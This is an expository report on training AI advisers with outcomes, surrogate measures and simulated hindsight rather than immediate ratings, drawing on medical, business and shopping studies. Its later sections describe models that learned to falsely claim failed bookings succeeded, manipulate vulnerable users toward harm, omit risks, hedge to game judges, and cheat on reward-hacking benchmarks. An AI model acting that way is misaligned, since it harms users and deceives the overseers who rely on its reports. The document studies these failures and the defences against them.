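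Pei and colleagues then tested the system on 571 patients at a Beijing hospital, refitting the critic but not retraining the language model. The system's advantage was 0.058, with an interval from −0.043 to 0.172. Random dosing scored the same as the doctors, although the researchers had adjusted all the policies to stay closer to actual practice. Because the test didn't separate random doses from doctors' doses, it gives little evidence about the system. Replacing the language model with a numerical model that imitated doctors gave similar gains, so the language model's main contribution was to make the recommendation easier to read and review.

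Doctors may also respond to advice without following it. *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026) sorts physicians' treatment plans into those the advice mentioned, those next to them on the grid of doses, and all others. If advice to give a high dose leads a doctor to give a medium one, the patient's recovery is an outcome of the medium dose. A developer who records only whether the doctor "followed" or "ignored" the advice will attribute the recovery to the wrong treatment.

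### Business advice: a judge's reward and an outcome-based test

Advice to companies has the same difficulty, because a firm that raises its prices can't also find out what would have happened if it had cut costs. Researchers at Intuit, which makes accounting software, trained a 27-billion-parameter model to recommend one action that would increase a firm's gross profit (Ben Shoham, Harsola and colleagues, 2026, *GRPO for Financial Advice Generation*).

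The reward came from Claude Opus 4.5, which checked each recommendation against ten yes-or-no criteria, such as whether it cited a number from the accounts and whether it acknowledged the main risk. Advice that Claude considered seriously harmful got zero. Claude made these judgements without knowing the outcomes, so the study isn't an example of training on outcomes.

The researchers afterwards used outcomes to test the recommendations. Another language model matched each recommendation to one of 60 business actions, or to none. For 49 of the actions, the researchers had enough past data to make doubly robust estimates of the effect on the following year's growth in gross profit. They made separate estimates for firms that were more and less likely to take the action. They then assigned each new recommendation the estimated effect for its action and type of firm.

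| Model | Judge's score out of 10 | Estimated gain in profit growth |
|---|---|---|
| Trained model | 9.514 | 0.0228 |
| Same model, untrained | 8.457 | 0.0170 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 9.365 | 0.0104 |
| GPT-5.4 | 8.949 | 0.0082 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 8.712 | 0.0028 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 8.982 | −0.0025 |

Ben Shoham and colleagues emphasise that the trained model's estimated gain is about twice that of the best commercial model. But the untrained model was already ahead of Claude Opus 4.6, which accounts for just over half of the final lead. Training on the judge's opinion was associated with better estimated results, but among the five models that weren't trained on it, the judge's scores were not a useful guide to the estimated gain. The judge ranked the untrained model last of the five, although it came first on the outcome data.

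The estimates have the weakness of any comparison without random assignment. An owner may raise prices because a large new customer has just signed up, and if the accounts don't show this yet, the customer's orders will look like an effect of the higher prices. The published intervals are also too narrow, because they cover only the variation between five runs of each model, and an error in the estimated effect of an action would affect all five. The test also ignores most of the wording of the advice, so a shrewd plan for renegotiating with one supplier scores the same as a clumsy one.

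A developer could also build preference pairs from such estimates, marking the recommendation with the higher estimated effect as preferred. The developer shouldn't then test the model on the same estimates, because it would have learned their errors too.

AI business advice may help some people and harm others even when its average effect is close to zero. In a randomised trial, Otis, Clarke and colleagues (2024) gave 640 Kenyan entrepreneurs either a GPT-4 assistant on WhatsApp or a standard business guide, and couldn't detect an average effect on the businesses. In another version of the paper, Delecourt, Holtz, Koning and their co-authors report that the effect was 0.27 standard deviations greater for entrepreneurs who were already doing well than for those doing poorly. If the true average was zero and the groups were equally large, the assistant helped the first group and harmed the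 second by the same amount. Like Meta's trial of AdLlama, this trial randomised access to the assistant, so it can't show which of the assistant's answers helped or did harm.

### When a trial is needed and when it would be wrong

Only a trial can provide reliable pairs when the records omit the reasons for past choices and practice didn't vary by chance, because a more elaborate estimate can't recover the missing information. The invented hospital without severity records would need a trial. So would anyone with a new kind of advice that no one has followed, because there are no cases to reweight. A developer should also stop relying on records when two reasonable methods disagree about which option is better. In Pei and colleagues' test, for example, the doubly robust estimate put a numerical system modelled on Komorowski and colleagues' system below the doctors, while the second method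 put it above them.

It would be unethical to assign someone an option that experts have good reason to think is worse, or to run high-stakes experiments on people without their consent. Jeter and colleagues call it "patently unethical" to let a system learn by trial and error on real patients.

Trials are still possible where experts don't know which option is better. Komorowski and colleagues mention randomised trials that compared blood-pressure targets in sepsis and found no difference in mortality. A similar trial could compare two fluid doses that a panel of doctors considers equally defensible, with the patients' consent and a rule for stopping early if one group does worse. It couldn't test the unusual doses that a critic trained on old records might rate highest.

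For those, the developer can ask specialists to compare the candidates without an outcome and label the result as a foresight judgement. The developer could also use simulated patients, though a simulator built from the same records will have the same gaps. If the specialists can't agree either, it is better to leave the pair out, because a preference model can't distinguish a guessed winner from a well-supported one.

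## Outcomes that come too late: early measures and simulated results

Even a well-run trial may produce its result too late for training. FutureWorld rewards a model the day after the model makes a forecast, but the developer of a careers assistant may have to wait three years to find out how its users fared, and will probably have replaced the assistant several times by then. The old answers can still form preference pairs for a new model, but they contain the old model's mistakes, and the new model may make different ones.

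The world may also have changed. Suppose that in 2019 an assistant advised people to train as hotel managers, and a judge graded the advice in 2021, when the pandemic had emptied many hotels. The judge would rate almost any alternative higher. A model trained on that judgement would steer people away from hotel work just as hotels were hiring again.

Unfinished cases are harder to notice, because they look like failures. In an invented example, an assistant tells some people to apply for jobs at once and others to retrain first:

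| Advice | In work after six months | In work after three years |
|---|---|---|
| Apply now | 50% | 60% |
| Retrain first | 5% | 75% |

Suppose the developer pairs people at random after six months and keeps the pairs in which exactly one person has a job. "Apply now" wins 95% of these pairs. If the developer does the same after three years, "retrain first" wins 67%.

If the developer dropped the unfinished cases from the six-month data, everyone left would have a job, so there would be nothing to compare. The record of someone who is still retraining gives only a lower limit on how long they will take to find a job, just as a living liver-cancer patient's record gives only a lower limit on survival time. The developer should also compare people at the same interval after the advice, because someone who received it a year ago has had longer to find work than someone who received it last month.

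### Early measures and what they must carry

Sometimes the developer can avoid the wait by using an early measure that predicts the later outcome. *The Surrogate Index* (Athey, Chetty and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of cancer researchers using the size of a tumour to stand in for survival, and describes how to combine several early measures into one prediction.

The developer starts with old records that contain both the early measures and the late outcome, and fits a formula that predicts the late outcome from the early measures. In a new experiment, the developer waits only for the early measures and puts them into the formula. The estimated effect of advice A compared with advice B is then

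$$\text{average of } m(S) \text{ under A} \;-\; \text{average of } m(S) \text{ under B}$$

where $S$ stands for one person's early measures and $m(S)$ for the late outcome that the formula predicts from them.

Suppose that in the old records, 60% of people who had a job after 18 months also had one after nine years, compared with 30% of those who didn't. In the new experiment, A gets 50% of people into work within 18 months and B gets 40%. The predicted employment rates after nine years are 45% for A and 42% for B, so A's rate should be three percentage points higher than B's.

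Athey and colleagues tried the method on a job-training experiment in California with nine years of results. The first six quarters would have been enough to estimate the programme's effect on average employment, with a standard error 35% smaller than the direct estimate's. *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) explains that the error can shrink because the prediction leaves out variation in the late outcome that is unrelated to the treatment.

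*The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) sets out the three assumptions behind the method. The first is that no confounder is missing from the records, and random assignment removes the need for it. The second, comparability, is that early measures predict the late outcome in the new experiment just as they did in the old records. The third and most demanding, surrogacy, is that the advice affects the late outcome only through the early measures. Once the developer knows someone's early measures and background, learning which advice that person received must not improve the prediction of the late outcome.

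Surrogacy would fail in the example if A worked by pushing people into the first temporary job they could find. If only 50% of A's early jobholders had work after nine years, instead of 60%, A's true average would be 40%, below B's 42%. Choosing by the early measure would then favour the worse advice.

*Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar case at Facebook. For a random group of users, the company removed several quality controls from the system that ranked posts. The controls against clickbait and against pages that exist to carry advertisements made the biggest difference. After a month, these users were more active than others by most measures and were shown about 0.4% more items. After two years, they were less active. Training the ranking system on the first month's activity would have taught it to drop the controls for everyone.

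Such reversals seem to be rare. Sigerson and colleagues summarise a workshop of 26 experts from 15 online platforms and four universities, most of whom weren't very worried about reversals. The largest published check, in *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool* (2023), used 200 experiments at Netflix. According to Sigerson and colleagues, in 95% of them the decision on whether to launch a change would have been the same after two weeks as after two months.

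But two months is a short time for career advice, and the workshop listed changes to content quality among the exceptions. Chatbot advice is probably another exception, because a flattering or exaggerated answer, like clickbait, is most attractive before anyone has relied on it.

An early measure can also improve on average while getting worse for the people whose outcome is most in doubt. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) describes a change that greatly increases activity among subscribers who were unlikely to leave and slightly reduces it among those who were likely to. If 900 loyal subscribers each spend an extra hour a week on a service and 100 wavering ones each spend half an hour less, average use rises by 51 minutes a week, but the wavering subscribers are now closer to leaving.

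An early measure is more likely to stop predicting the later outcome when a model is trained on it than when it is used in an ordinary experiment, because the model learns to raise the measure by any means available. In one workshop participant's example, activity after 7 days had predicted activity after 60. A company that sends everyone a notification every seventh day can raise 7-day activity without raising 60-day activity as much as the past relationship would suggest.

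Researchers disagree somewhat about how elaborate an early measure needs to be. Workshop participants found it hard to improve on a short-run version of the outcome, such as one week's activity as a predictor of six months' activity. But *Targeting for long-term outcomes* uses 18-month revenue to compare ways of deciding whom to treat. Decisions based on an index that predicted 18-month revenue detectably beat existing practice, while decisions optimised directly for revenue in the first one to six months did not. The two findings are compatible because workshop participants mostly considered whether an early measure led to the same yes-or-no decision as the late one. Preference training is closer to the targeting problem because it depends on many small differences between answers.

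Either way, the developer needs some late outcomes to check the early measure against. The workshop concluded that even a few long experiments are valuable, although a company needs many to build an index from experiments alone. The check has to use the same kind of change that the measure will be used to judge, because a measure that works for notifications can mislead for ranking. The developer also has to repeat the check as the product changes. The smaller standard error can give false confidence, because it doesn't include the error from a failed assumption.

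### Simulating the outcome

When no early measure is good enough, a developer can ask a model to simulate what would happen. Liang and colleagues trained their more honest shopping chatbot in this way, and call the method Reinforcement Learning from Hindsight Simulation (RLHS). They define the user's utility as the sum of rewards over the steps that follow a conversation:

$$U = \sum_{t=0}^{N} \gamma^t r_t$$

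Here $r_t$ measures how well things go for the user at step $t$, and $N$ is the number of steps. The discount factor $\gamma$, which lies between 0 and 1, gives later steps less weight.

The foresight value of a conversation is the utility that the user expects after it, given what they believe at that point. The hindsight value is the utility expected under a simulator's beliefs about the world. Both are predictions, but the chatbot's reply shapes the user's beliefs, while the developer can keep the reply out of the simulator's prompt.

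Suppose that a shop's records don't state whether its cheapest television shows 8K, and a simulator estimates a 30% chance that it does. A suitable purchase is worth 1, an unsuitable one −1 and no purchase 0. One chatbot claims that the set shows 8K, so the buyer is 95% sure that it does and buys it. The foresight value is 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.90. Another chatbot admits that it doesn't know, and the buyer buys nothing, so the value is 0 and a judge who relies on the buyer's expectations prefers the first chatbot's unsupported claim.

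The simulator is not given the claim, so the set shows 8K in only 30% of the simulated runs. The hindsight value of the false claim is 0.30 − 0.70 = −0.40, and the honest reply scores higher. A bolder claim could raise the foresight value to nearly 1, but the hindsight value would stay at −0.40.

The reply still affects the simulated result by changing what the buyer does, as it should, because bad advice harms people through their choices. But the reply can't change how the chosen television performs. If the simulator's prompt included the conversation, a language model might treat the chatbot's claim as a fact, and training would again reward exaggeration.

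An inaccurate simulator can therefore still be useful. If it put the chance of 8K at 45%, the false claim would be worth −0.10 and the honest reply would still score higher. At 60%, the false claim would be worth +0.20 and would score higher than the honest reply, so accuracy matters, but the chatbot would gain nothing by exaggerating further. The judge still reads the conversation as well as the simulated result, so a charming reply can earn a better grade in ways this argument doesn't cover.

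### The shopping, restaurant and course experiments

Liang and colleagues built three tasks in which a chatbot helps a customer choose a product, a restaurant or an online course. Each task has ten categories, such as televisions or Italian restaurants. The customer has three options, each with a price and eight features. The chatbot is given the full list, but the customer has to ask about the features. Some entries leave a feature unspecified, which gives the chatbot another chance to exaggerate.

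Llama-3.1-70B, a language model from Meta, played the customer. It visited two shops, talked to each one's chatbot and decided what to buy, if anything. The same model then simulated the outcome by revealing whether the purchase met the customer's requirement. After that, the customer chose the shop with the better service. For comparison, the researchers also collected choices made before the outcome was revealed. They used 10,000 pairs per task to train two smaller models, Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B.

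True utility is again 0 for buying nothing and −1 for buying an unsuitable item. For a suitable item, it is the price of the cheapest suitable option divided by the price paid. In one case, the two televisions that could play 3D films cost $1,475 and $1,807. A customer who needed 3D would get a utility of 1 from buying the first and 0.82 from buying the second.

These are the shopping results for Llama-2-7B, with satisfaction also on a scale from −1 to 1:

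| Training method | Source of the simulated outcome | Satisfaction | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | None, immediate ratings | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| PPO | Llama-3.1-70B | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| PPO | Llama-2-7B itself | 0.49 | 0.12 |
| DPO | None, immediate ratings | 0.95 | −0.51 |
| DPO | Llama-3.1-70B | 0.35 | 0.18 |

A satisfaction score of 0.97 is almost five stars out of five. A true utility of −0.71 means that at least 71% of the simulated customers bought something unsuitable, because only unsuitable purchases score below zero. A developer who monitored only satisfaction would have chosen the most harmful model in the table.

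Immediate ratings did more harm with PPO than with DPO. With PPO, the model keeps writing new answers during training, so it probably has more chances to find claims that the preference model overrates.

The best evidence for the theory comes from using the small model, Llama-2-7B, as its own simulator. It simulated outcomes less accurately than the model ten times its size, but training on its simulations still raised true utility from −0.71 to 0.12. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from keeping the outcome separate from the sales talk.

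Llama-3-8B showed the same pattern with restaurants and courses, where training on immediate ratings raised satisfaction and lowered true utility. Learning to mislead shoppers apparently also made the model less reliable on questions unrelated to shopping. On a test of factual question-answering, it scored 0.57 before the shopping training, 0.50 after training on immediate ratings and 0.58 after training on simulated outcomes.

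In the study with 200 real people, the chatbot trained on simulated outcomes also had a higher true utility (0.43) than the one trained on immediate feedback (−0.16). People's immediate ratings correlated significantly with true utility for the first chatbot but not for the second.

The 200 people were spread over only ten shopping scenarios with prewritten replies, so people in the same scenario tended to have similar results. The published p-values, some as low as 4 × 10⁻⁸, are therefore probably too low, though the differences are large.

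Liang and colleagues also checked whether the simulated customer behaved like a person. In ten scenarios with 30 people each, it preferred the same shop as the majority every time, and its purchases matched people's 95% of the time. Ten scenarios are too few to be conclusive, because a simulated customer that agreed with the majority 74% of the time would still match it in all ten about one time in twenty.

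### How far ahead the simulation has to run

The shopping task needs only one reveal. Other advice has consequences that continue for years, and a simulation has to stop somewhere. Liang and colleagues prove a limit on the error from stopping after $N$ steps. For the difference in utility between two models, the error is at most

$$\frac{\gamma^{N+1}\,(r_{\max} - r_{\min})}{1-\gamma}$$

where $r_{\max}$ and $r_{\min}$ are the highest and lowest possible rewards for one step. With rewards between −1 and 1 and 50 steps, the limit depends heavily on the discount factor:

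| Discount factor | Largest possible difference within the simulated steps | Largest possible error from the missing steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 19.9 | 0.09 |
| 0.99 | 80 | 120 |

The missing steps hardly matter with a factor of 0.9, but with 0.99 they could reverse any verdict based on the first 50 steps, so the bound gives no assurance. Bringing the bound back down to 0.09 would take about 760 steps.

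The bound is therefore tight only when late outcomes count for very little. If each step is a week, a discount factor of 0.9 gives an event a year away about 0.4% of the weight of one today. Few people would discount the future that steeply when choosing a career or a treatment. The bound also covers only the error from stopping early and assumes the simulated steps are right.

### What a simulator can't teach

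The simulator in the shopping task could check each purchase against a complete list of product facts, but no such list exists for predicting whether a career change will make someone happier. A language model can write a plausible account of the next five years, but only from what it has already learned. If it has wrongly learned that a certain supplement cures insomnia, its simulated customers will sleep better after taking the supplement, and training will reward the chatbot for recommending it. Running more simulations would only repeat the error, and correcting it requires records of how real people slept.

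The simulation also has to reveal enough about the options the user didn't choose. Liang and colleagues give an example in which a customer wants the cheapest dishwasher with adjustable racks. Options A and B both have them, but A costs $950 and B costs $770. The chatbot trained on simulated outcomes says that only A has them. The customer buys A, learns that its racks adjust and has no reason to complain, although B would have saved $180. The simulation revealed facts only about the item the customer bought, so training didn't discourage the chatbot from hiding a better one. The researchers also tested a version that revealed the facts about every option, but outside a simulation few buyers learn that much about the products they rejected.

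Both trained models were small when the researchers used them and are now old. A more capable model might exaggerate more skilfully, but it might also be a better simulator, and these experiments can't show which effect would be larger.

Later researchers have built richer simulations. *Measuring and Teaching Language Model Agents to Act on Delayed Consequences* (2026) trains a model with 27 billion parameters on simulated businesses. The simulator can replay a business exactly from a stored starting point, so a developer can try several decisions in the same situation and see the outcome of each, which a hospital cannot do with a patient. The results also suggest testing changes to the model's instructions before any training, which takes few resources. When the instructions included advice about wholesalers and formulas for adjusting to stock shortages, the model beat a reference result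 37.5% of the time, up from 8.3%.

Another approach is to make the simulated user more realistic. *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (2026) points out that real users often notice that an answer is incomplete but just rephrase their request. It trains simulators to produce the user's unspoken opinion along with the next message, and uses that opinion to reward an assistant. This should give a better estimate of what users think during the conversation, but the opinion is still a foresight judgement because the simulated user hasn't yet acted on the answer.

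Simulators can also develop faults during training. *OdysSim* (2026) describes training a model to imitate people, using language-model judges that deducted points for mistakes. The model learned to write short, generic replies, which contain fewer claims that a judge could fault. If a simulated customer reacted to a bad purchase in the same vague way, the assistant would receive almost no signal that anything had gone wrong. Developers should therefore compare simulated reactions with real ones, including their length and how often they contain a complaint.

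### Real users who acted on the advice

The shoppers in these experiments had nothing of their own at stake. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence about real decisions. It used language models to classify 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's assistant, Claude (two of the four authors work at Anthropic). The classification identified conversations that could lead users to believe something false, or to hand over moral judgements or personal decisions to the assistant. In a separate sample of more than 500,000 user-rated conversations, those with a moderate or severe risk of this received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average.

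The share was well below average when there were signs that a user had acted against their own values. Typically, the user had sent a partner or relative a message that Claude had drafted, and later made remarks such as "it wasn't me". This resembles the television buyer's change of mind, but the comparison with the average is partly circular. The researchers often identified these cases by the user's expressions of regret, which would leave out people who were glad they had sent a drafted message. They also compared different conversations rather than following the same people from a good rating to a later regret.

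In the random sample, such cases made up 0.018% of conversations, or about 270 of the 1.5 million. Sharma and colleagues consider this a lower limit, because they could see regret only if the user expressed it in the same conversation. Someone whose relationship ended a month later would rarely return to that chat to report it.

Some users never recognised the harm. In 0.048% of conversations, a user showed signs of having adopted a false belief with the assistant's encouragement. Some had ended relationships or lost money as a result, but most still held the belief, and these conversations had a higher rate of thumbs-up ratings than average. Asking users again later would not have corrected these ratings. The accuracy of a hindsight judgement depends on how much the rater knows about the outcome, so a developer needs an independent record of what happened wherever one exists.

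An ordinary preference model doesn't seem to compensate for this. Sharma and colleagues wrote 360 prompts designed to invite harmful deference, had Claude Sonnet 4.5 answer each one 32 times, and selected the answers that scored highest on a preference model trained for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. This selection made little difference to how often the answers encouraged such deference. They suggest preference training that accounts for users' long-term outcomes.

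Longer experiments also found a gap between how people felt during a conversation and how much it helped them. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025), people talked to an assistant over a month. A relationship-seeking version improved their mood during conversations by 2.5 percentage points more than a relationship-avoiding one. This benefit faded with repeated use, and the relationship-seeking version produced no measured improvement in loneliness, anxiety or general well-being. Sharma and colleagues cite a second randomised trial, by Luettgau and colleagues, that also found no lasting benefit.

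Asking raters to think further ahead doesn't replace following people up. *Diagnosing and Repairing Persona Collapse in LLM Advice* (2026) has raters rank advice once by what the person would most want now and once by what would help in the longer term. Separating the rankings is sensible because comforting advice may not help, but the second ranking is still a prediction made without knowing the outcome.

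A developer could instead ask a random sample of consenting users, a few weeks after they sought advice, whether they followed it, what happened and whether they would do the same again. The sample has to include people who have stopped using the assistant, because those with the most regret may be among them. The developer should also compare people who have used the assistant for the same length of time. In *Tailored to you* (2026), a study of personalised chatbots, ratings of usefulness rose from session to session whether or not the chatbot was personalised, so a later rating can be higher for reasons unrelated to the quality of the advice.

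## What a model can learn to exploit

A user's judgement weeks later is better evidence of whether advice was good than their first rating. But training reinforces whatever makes that judgement more favourable, which can include pressure on the user as well as good advice. Any outcome used for training has this weakness if the model can affect it or can word its answers to fit whatever happens.

### Forecasts that make themselves true

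Suppose a widely read model publishes the probability that a bank will fail this month. The chance is 10% if depositors stay calm, and they do stay calm if the model publishes 10%, so that forecast is correct. If it publishes 98% instead, depositors rush to withdraw their money, which raises the chance of failure to 98% and makes that forecast correct too.

Researchers call this performative prediction. The survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) defines it as when making a prediction can change reality, and studies cases where the change makes the prediction come true or fail. *Machine Learning as Performative Materialist Practice* (2026) recounts a well-known example from finance, in which sociologists found that the Black-Scholes-Merton formula for pricing options "made itself true" because traders began to use it.

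A proper scoring rule doesn't solve the problem. If $q(p)$ is the chance that the bank fails after the model publishes $p$, the expected Brier score is

$$(p - q(p))^2 + q(p)\,(1 - q(p))$$

The first term is zero for both forecasts. When a forecast can't affect the event, the second term is the same for every forecast, but here it is 0.09 for the calm forecast and 0.02 for the alarm. A lower score is better, so the alarm, which ruins the bank, gets the better score.

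Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, looked for rules under which the best-scoring forecast is one that the forecaster still believes after publishing it. For yes-or-no questions, a rule can bring the best-scoring forecast arbitrarily close to this ideal if the forecast's influence is limited. They prove that this is impossible for questions with more than two possible results. Even a perfect rule of this kind wouldn't save the bank, because a forecast of 98% also stays true after publication. Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, similarly concludes that social events can always be predicted accurately, however much the predictions influence them, but that the accurate predictions are often undesirable.

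The model can cause a run without planning to. Say it raises a false alarm about one bank in 20. Failures then rise from 10% of banks to 14.4%, and a model retrained on the new records will raise its forecasts, causing more runs. *Actions Have Consequences* (2026) describes a related result from earlier research, in which heavy reliance on a model's predictions led to more false positives once the model was retrained on cases it had already made predictions about.

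A forecast can also prevent what it predicts. If a warning that a bank will fail leads the central bank to lend it money, and it survives, training will count the warning as a mistake. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) points out that preventing an illness is often the purpose of predicting it. As with the closed bridges, a model trained on what happened after its warnings would learn to stop giving the warnings that worked.

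Neither problem arises when a model trains on archived news, since nobody in 2024 could react to a forecast that the model made later. FutureWorld's stored forecasts are also safe if nobody acts on them before the outcome is known. The risk begins when people act on the forecasts and the developer trains on the outcomes. If forecasts come true more often when people have seen them, that is a warning sign. To check for this, a developer can withhold a random share of the forecasts and compare how often the withheld and published ones come true. This would be reasonable for forecasts of restaurant queues, but publishing randomly chosen warnings about banks could cause the harm that the test is meant to detect.

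A model can also look accurate with its current users but become less accurate when more people start to use it. Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues (2026), in *Performative Learning Theory*, consider an app whose current users react to its predictions and whose future users may react differently. In the worst case, current users fulfil the predictions while the wider population does the opposite.

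Another defence is to ask for a separate forecast for each possible action. For example, the model might give a 3% chance of failure if the government guarantees deposits and 40% if it doesn't. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) describes scoring such a forecast on the action taken and the result that followed. The forecast for the other action remains untested. If the model wrongly gives a 90% chance of failure with a guarantee, the government won't offer one and the model will never be penalised for the error. To prevent this, someone would occasionally have to choose between acceptable actions at random, as with the two drugs.

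### Claims that fit any result

A model can hedge without influencing the outcome, so hedging is a risk even in share-price advice. Cui and colleagues sort each week's prices into one of five paths, such as a rally that fades or a sell-off that stabilises. They report that the trained student's top-ranked scenario matched the actual path 27.1% of the time, compared with 20% for random guessing. A judge that checked only whether an advisory included the actual path would fail most advisories that named one path and pass every advisory that listed all five.

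The advisories attach a likelihood to each scenario, but Cui and colleagues don't assume that the likelihoods are calibrated and leave the judge to weigh them, which leaves room for lenient grading. The student's bearish advisory for the $157 to $176 chart listed a fading rally, a sell-off and a flat week, so a lenient judge could have found a matching scenario after most weeks. Cui and colleagues didn't test whether training made their student hedge more.

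Suppose one adviser lists all five paths as possible, and two others each commit to a favourite. The second adviser picks the right path 60% of the time. The third is bluffing and picks it 20% of the time. When the developer then requires probabilities, the first adviser gives each path 20%, while the second and third each give their favourite 60% and every other path 10%.

| Adviser | Passes a check on whether it named the path | Average log score (higher is better) |
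|---|---|---|
| Names all five paths | 100% | −1.61 |
| Names one, right 60% of the time | 60% | −1.23 |
| Names one, right 20% of the time | 20% | −1.94 |

The simple check ranks the least informative adviser first, while the log score ranks the skilled adviser first and the bluffer last. The adviser who named everything should rank above the bluffer, because someone who can't tell the paths apart ought to admit it.

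This works only if the paths cover every possibility without overlapping, the probabilities add up to 100%, and a resolver decides which path occurred. The developer also has to choose the questions, because the model could otherwise earn excellent scores by choosing easy ones, such as whether the exchange will open on Monday. A missing probability should count as a bad forecast, or the model may learn to leave it out in weeks that are hard to forecast, much as Cursor's Composer learned to issue invalid commands on tasks it was likely to fail.

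Penalising cautious wording would be a mistake, because preference models may already undervalue it. *HARVE* (2026) tested eight openly available reward models on pairs of answers, one good and one altered to exploit the reward model. When the alteration removed hedges, one model scored the good answer higher only 21% of the time, and another 40%. A developer who grades only the prose could therefore get vague advice with one judge and overconfident advice with another. Scoring a probability separately limits both errors.

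To check whether hedging is increasing, the developer can compare each advisory with the results of 20 other weeks and count the weeks that a resolver would accept as fulfilling it. If an early version's advisories fit six weeks on average and a later version's fit 15, the later version has learned to claim less.

### Influencing the user or the record

Vague advice doesn't change the result, but a model that talks to the person who grades it can also influence the grade. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained a version of Llama-3-8B on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. The model learned harmful behaviour within a few rounds, although in most settings it had shown almost none at the start.

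In one setting, the model tried to book a flight for the user, but the booking tool failed. Users couldn't see the error and tended to give a poor rating when the model reported it. The model learned to claim the booking had succeeded, or to talk the user out of the trip, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather.

In a therapy-like setting, some users wanted encouragement to do something harmful, such as taking drugs, and rewarded the model for giving it. Even when only 2% of users did this, the model learned to identify them from their background descriptions and encourage them, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. It did so because it received the most reward by treating the two groups differently.

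Collecting ratings later does not always prevent this. In a third setting, users were unsure whether to try something harmful. If they did, the simulation gave them a good experience, and they rated the rest of the conversation more highly. These users had already acted on the advice, so their ratings were a kind of hindsight judgement, but the harm came too late to affect the ratings. The model learned to leave out the risks. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that this setting was unrealistic.

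They tried two defences. The first mixed in ordinary safety training, which made little difference in the therapy setting even when it supplied up to 75% of the data. The second used another language model to remove conversations with harmful replies from the training data. This often helped, but in the booking setting the model replaced the lie with more attempts to talk users out of booking, which are harder to detect. Standard tests for flattery and toxicity often showed no change after the harmful training. When only 2% of users were susceptible, the scores matched those of the original model.

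The study used no real users, and both the model and the feedback were simple. But milder versions of the problem have appeared in products. *Position* (2026), a paper arguing for models that serve users' well-being, cites OpenAI's decision to withdraw updates that had made its models too flattering.

In *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026) extended the experiments to 11 models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. Half of their simulated users were susceptible. They measured how much more harmful a model's replies were to susceptible users than to others. This gap shrank with model size in the therapy setting (correlation of −0.84) but grew with size in the other two settings, general advice and politics (correlations of 0.81 and 0.72).

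The researchers found part of the reason by changing the instructions in the advice setting. When they told the model it was a therapist, the link between size and harm disappeared. Larger models seemed better at responding to explicit cues to be careful, but also better at detecting when a user's writing style suggested they wanted approval. Safety training also mattered. In the therapy setting, two 7-billion-parameter models without it exploited users about as much as the smallest chat models did.

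A developer can't easily predict which models will become manipulative. Most of the seven safety tests that Eshuijs and colleagues tried did not reliably predict the later gap. The exception was a test for flattery, which predicted it well in the advice setting. Several models started with a gap of zero and then diverged. *Manipulation Is Task-Dependent* (2026) likewise reports, from six other environments, that manipulation is not a stable trait of a model. The developer therefore needs to measure the gap repeatedly during training, on the kinds of conversation used to train the model. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) describes a fuller test with real people, which records the model's manipulative tactics and the changes in participants' beliefs and decisions.

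The best defence is to judge the model by an outcome that the user's opinion can't change. For example, a developer can check an airline's records to catch a model that falsely claims to have booked a flight. Those records won't show whether the model talked people out of booking, so the developer should also count the users who came for a flight and left without one.

Models that can run programs may be able to alter the record itself. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) gives models tools and counts how often they cheat, for instance by exploiting the way the test measures performance. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 never cheated, GPT-4o cheated 0.9% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1-Zero cheated 13.9% of the time. DeepSeek made R1-Zero from DeepSeek-V3 by reinforcement learning on checkable answers. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of such failures, compares R1-Zero's rate with V3's, which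 was 0.6%. The difference suggests that the training encouraged cheating, but it comes from one family of models, and all the models named here date from 2025 or earlier.

A low rate of cheating before training is not very reassuring. If a model cheats in 0.6% of its answers and a developer samples 16 answers to each question, 9% of questions will get at least one answer that cheats. If those answers score highest, GRPO will make cheating more common each time they appear. This is mainly a danger for models that can reach the files, sensors or accounts that their resolver uses, unlike a share-price adviser, which can't edit the exchange's records. Blocking that access is usually simpler than training the model not to use it.

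### Rewarding results or approving steps

Some researchers conclude that developers should not reward distant outcomes at all. *The spectrum* (2022), from Ought, a non-profit that built research tools, argues for supervising the process by which a model reaches an answer. Before launch, engineers expected the James Webb Space Telescope to work because they understood its parts and how they fitted together. Similarly, Ought would train an AI business adviser to imitate actions that look good beforehand to a well-equipped human supervisor, instead of actions that look good in hindsight.

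Ought has two main reasons for not training models directly on outcomes. Outcomes are expensive or impossible to collect for long-term questions, and a capable enough model will eventually find ways to game any measure of them. But Ought concedes that training directly on a measure will almost always produce better results on that measure, so developers will be under pressure to train that way.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, turned the idea into a training method, Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. They are most concerned about plans with several steps, where an early step that looks harmless makes a later one score well. Ordinary reinforcement learning credits each step with the rewards that follow it as well as its own. MONA replaces those later rewards with an overseer's approval, $a_i$, so that training at step $i$ increases only

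$$r_i + a_i$$

where $r_i$ is the step's immediate reward.

The overseer approves a step if it seems likely to be useful later, and training doesn't reward the step for later benefits that the overseer failed to foresee. The model can therefore learn to prepare for the future, but only in ways that the overseer understands.

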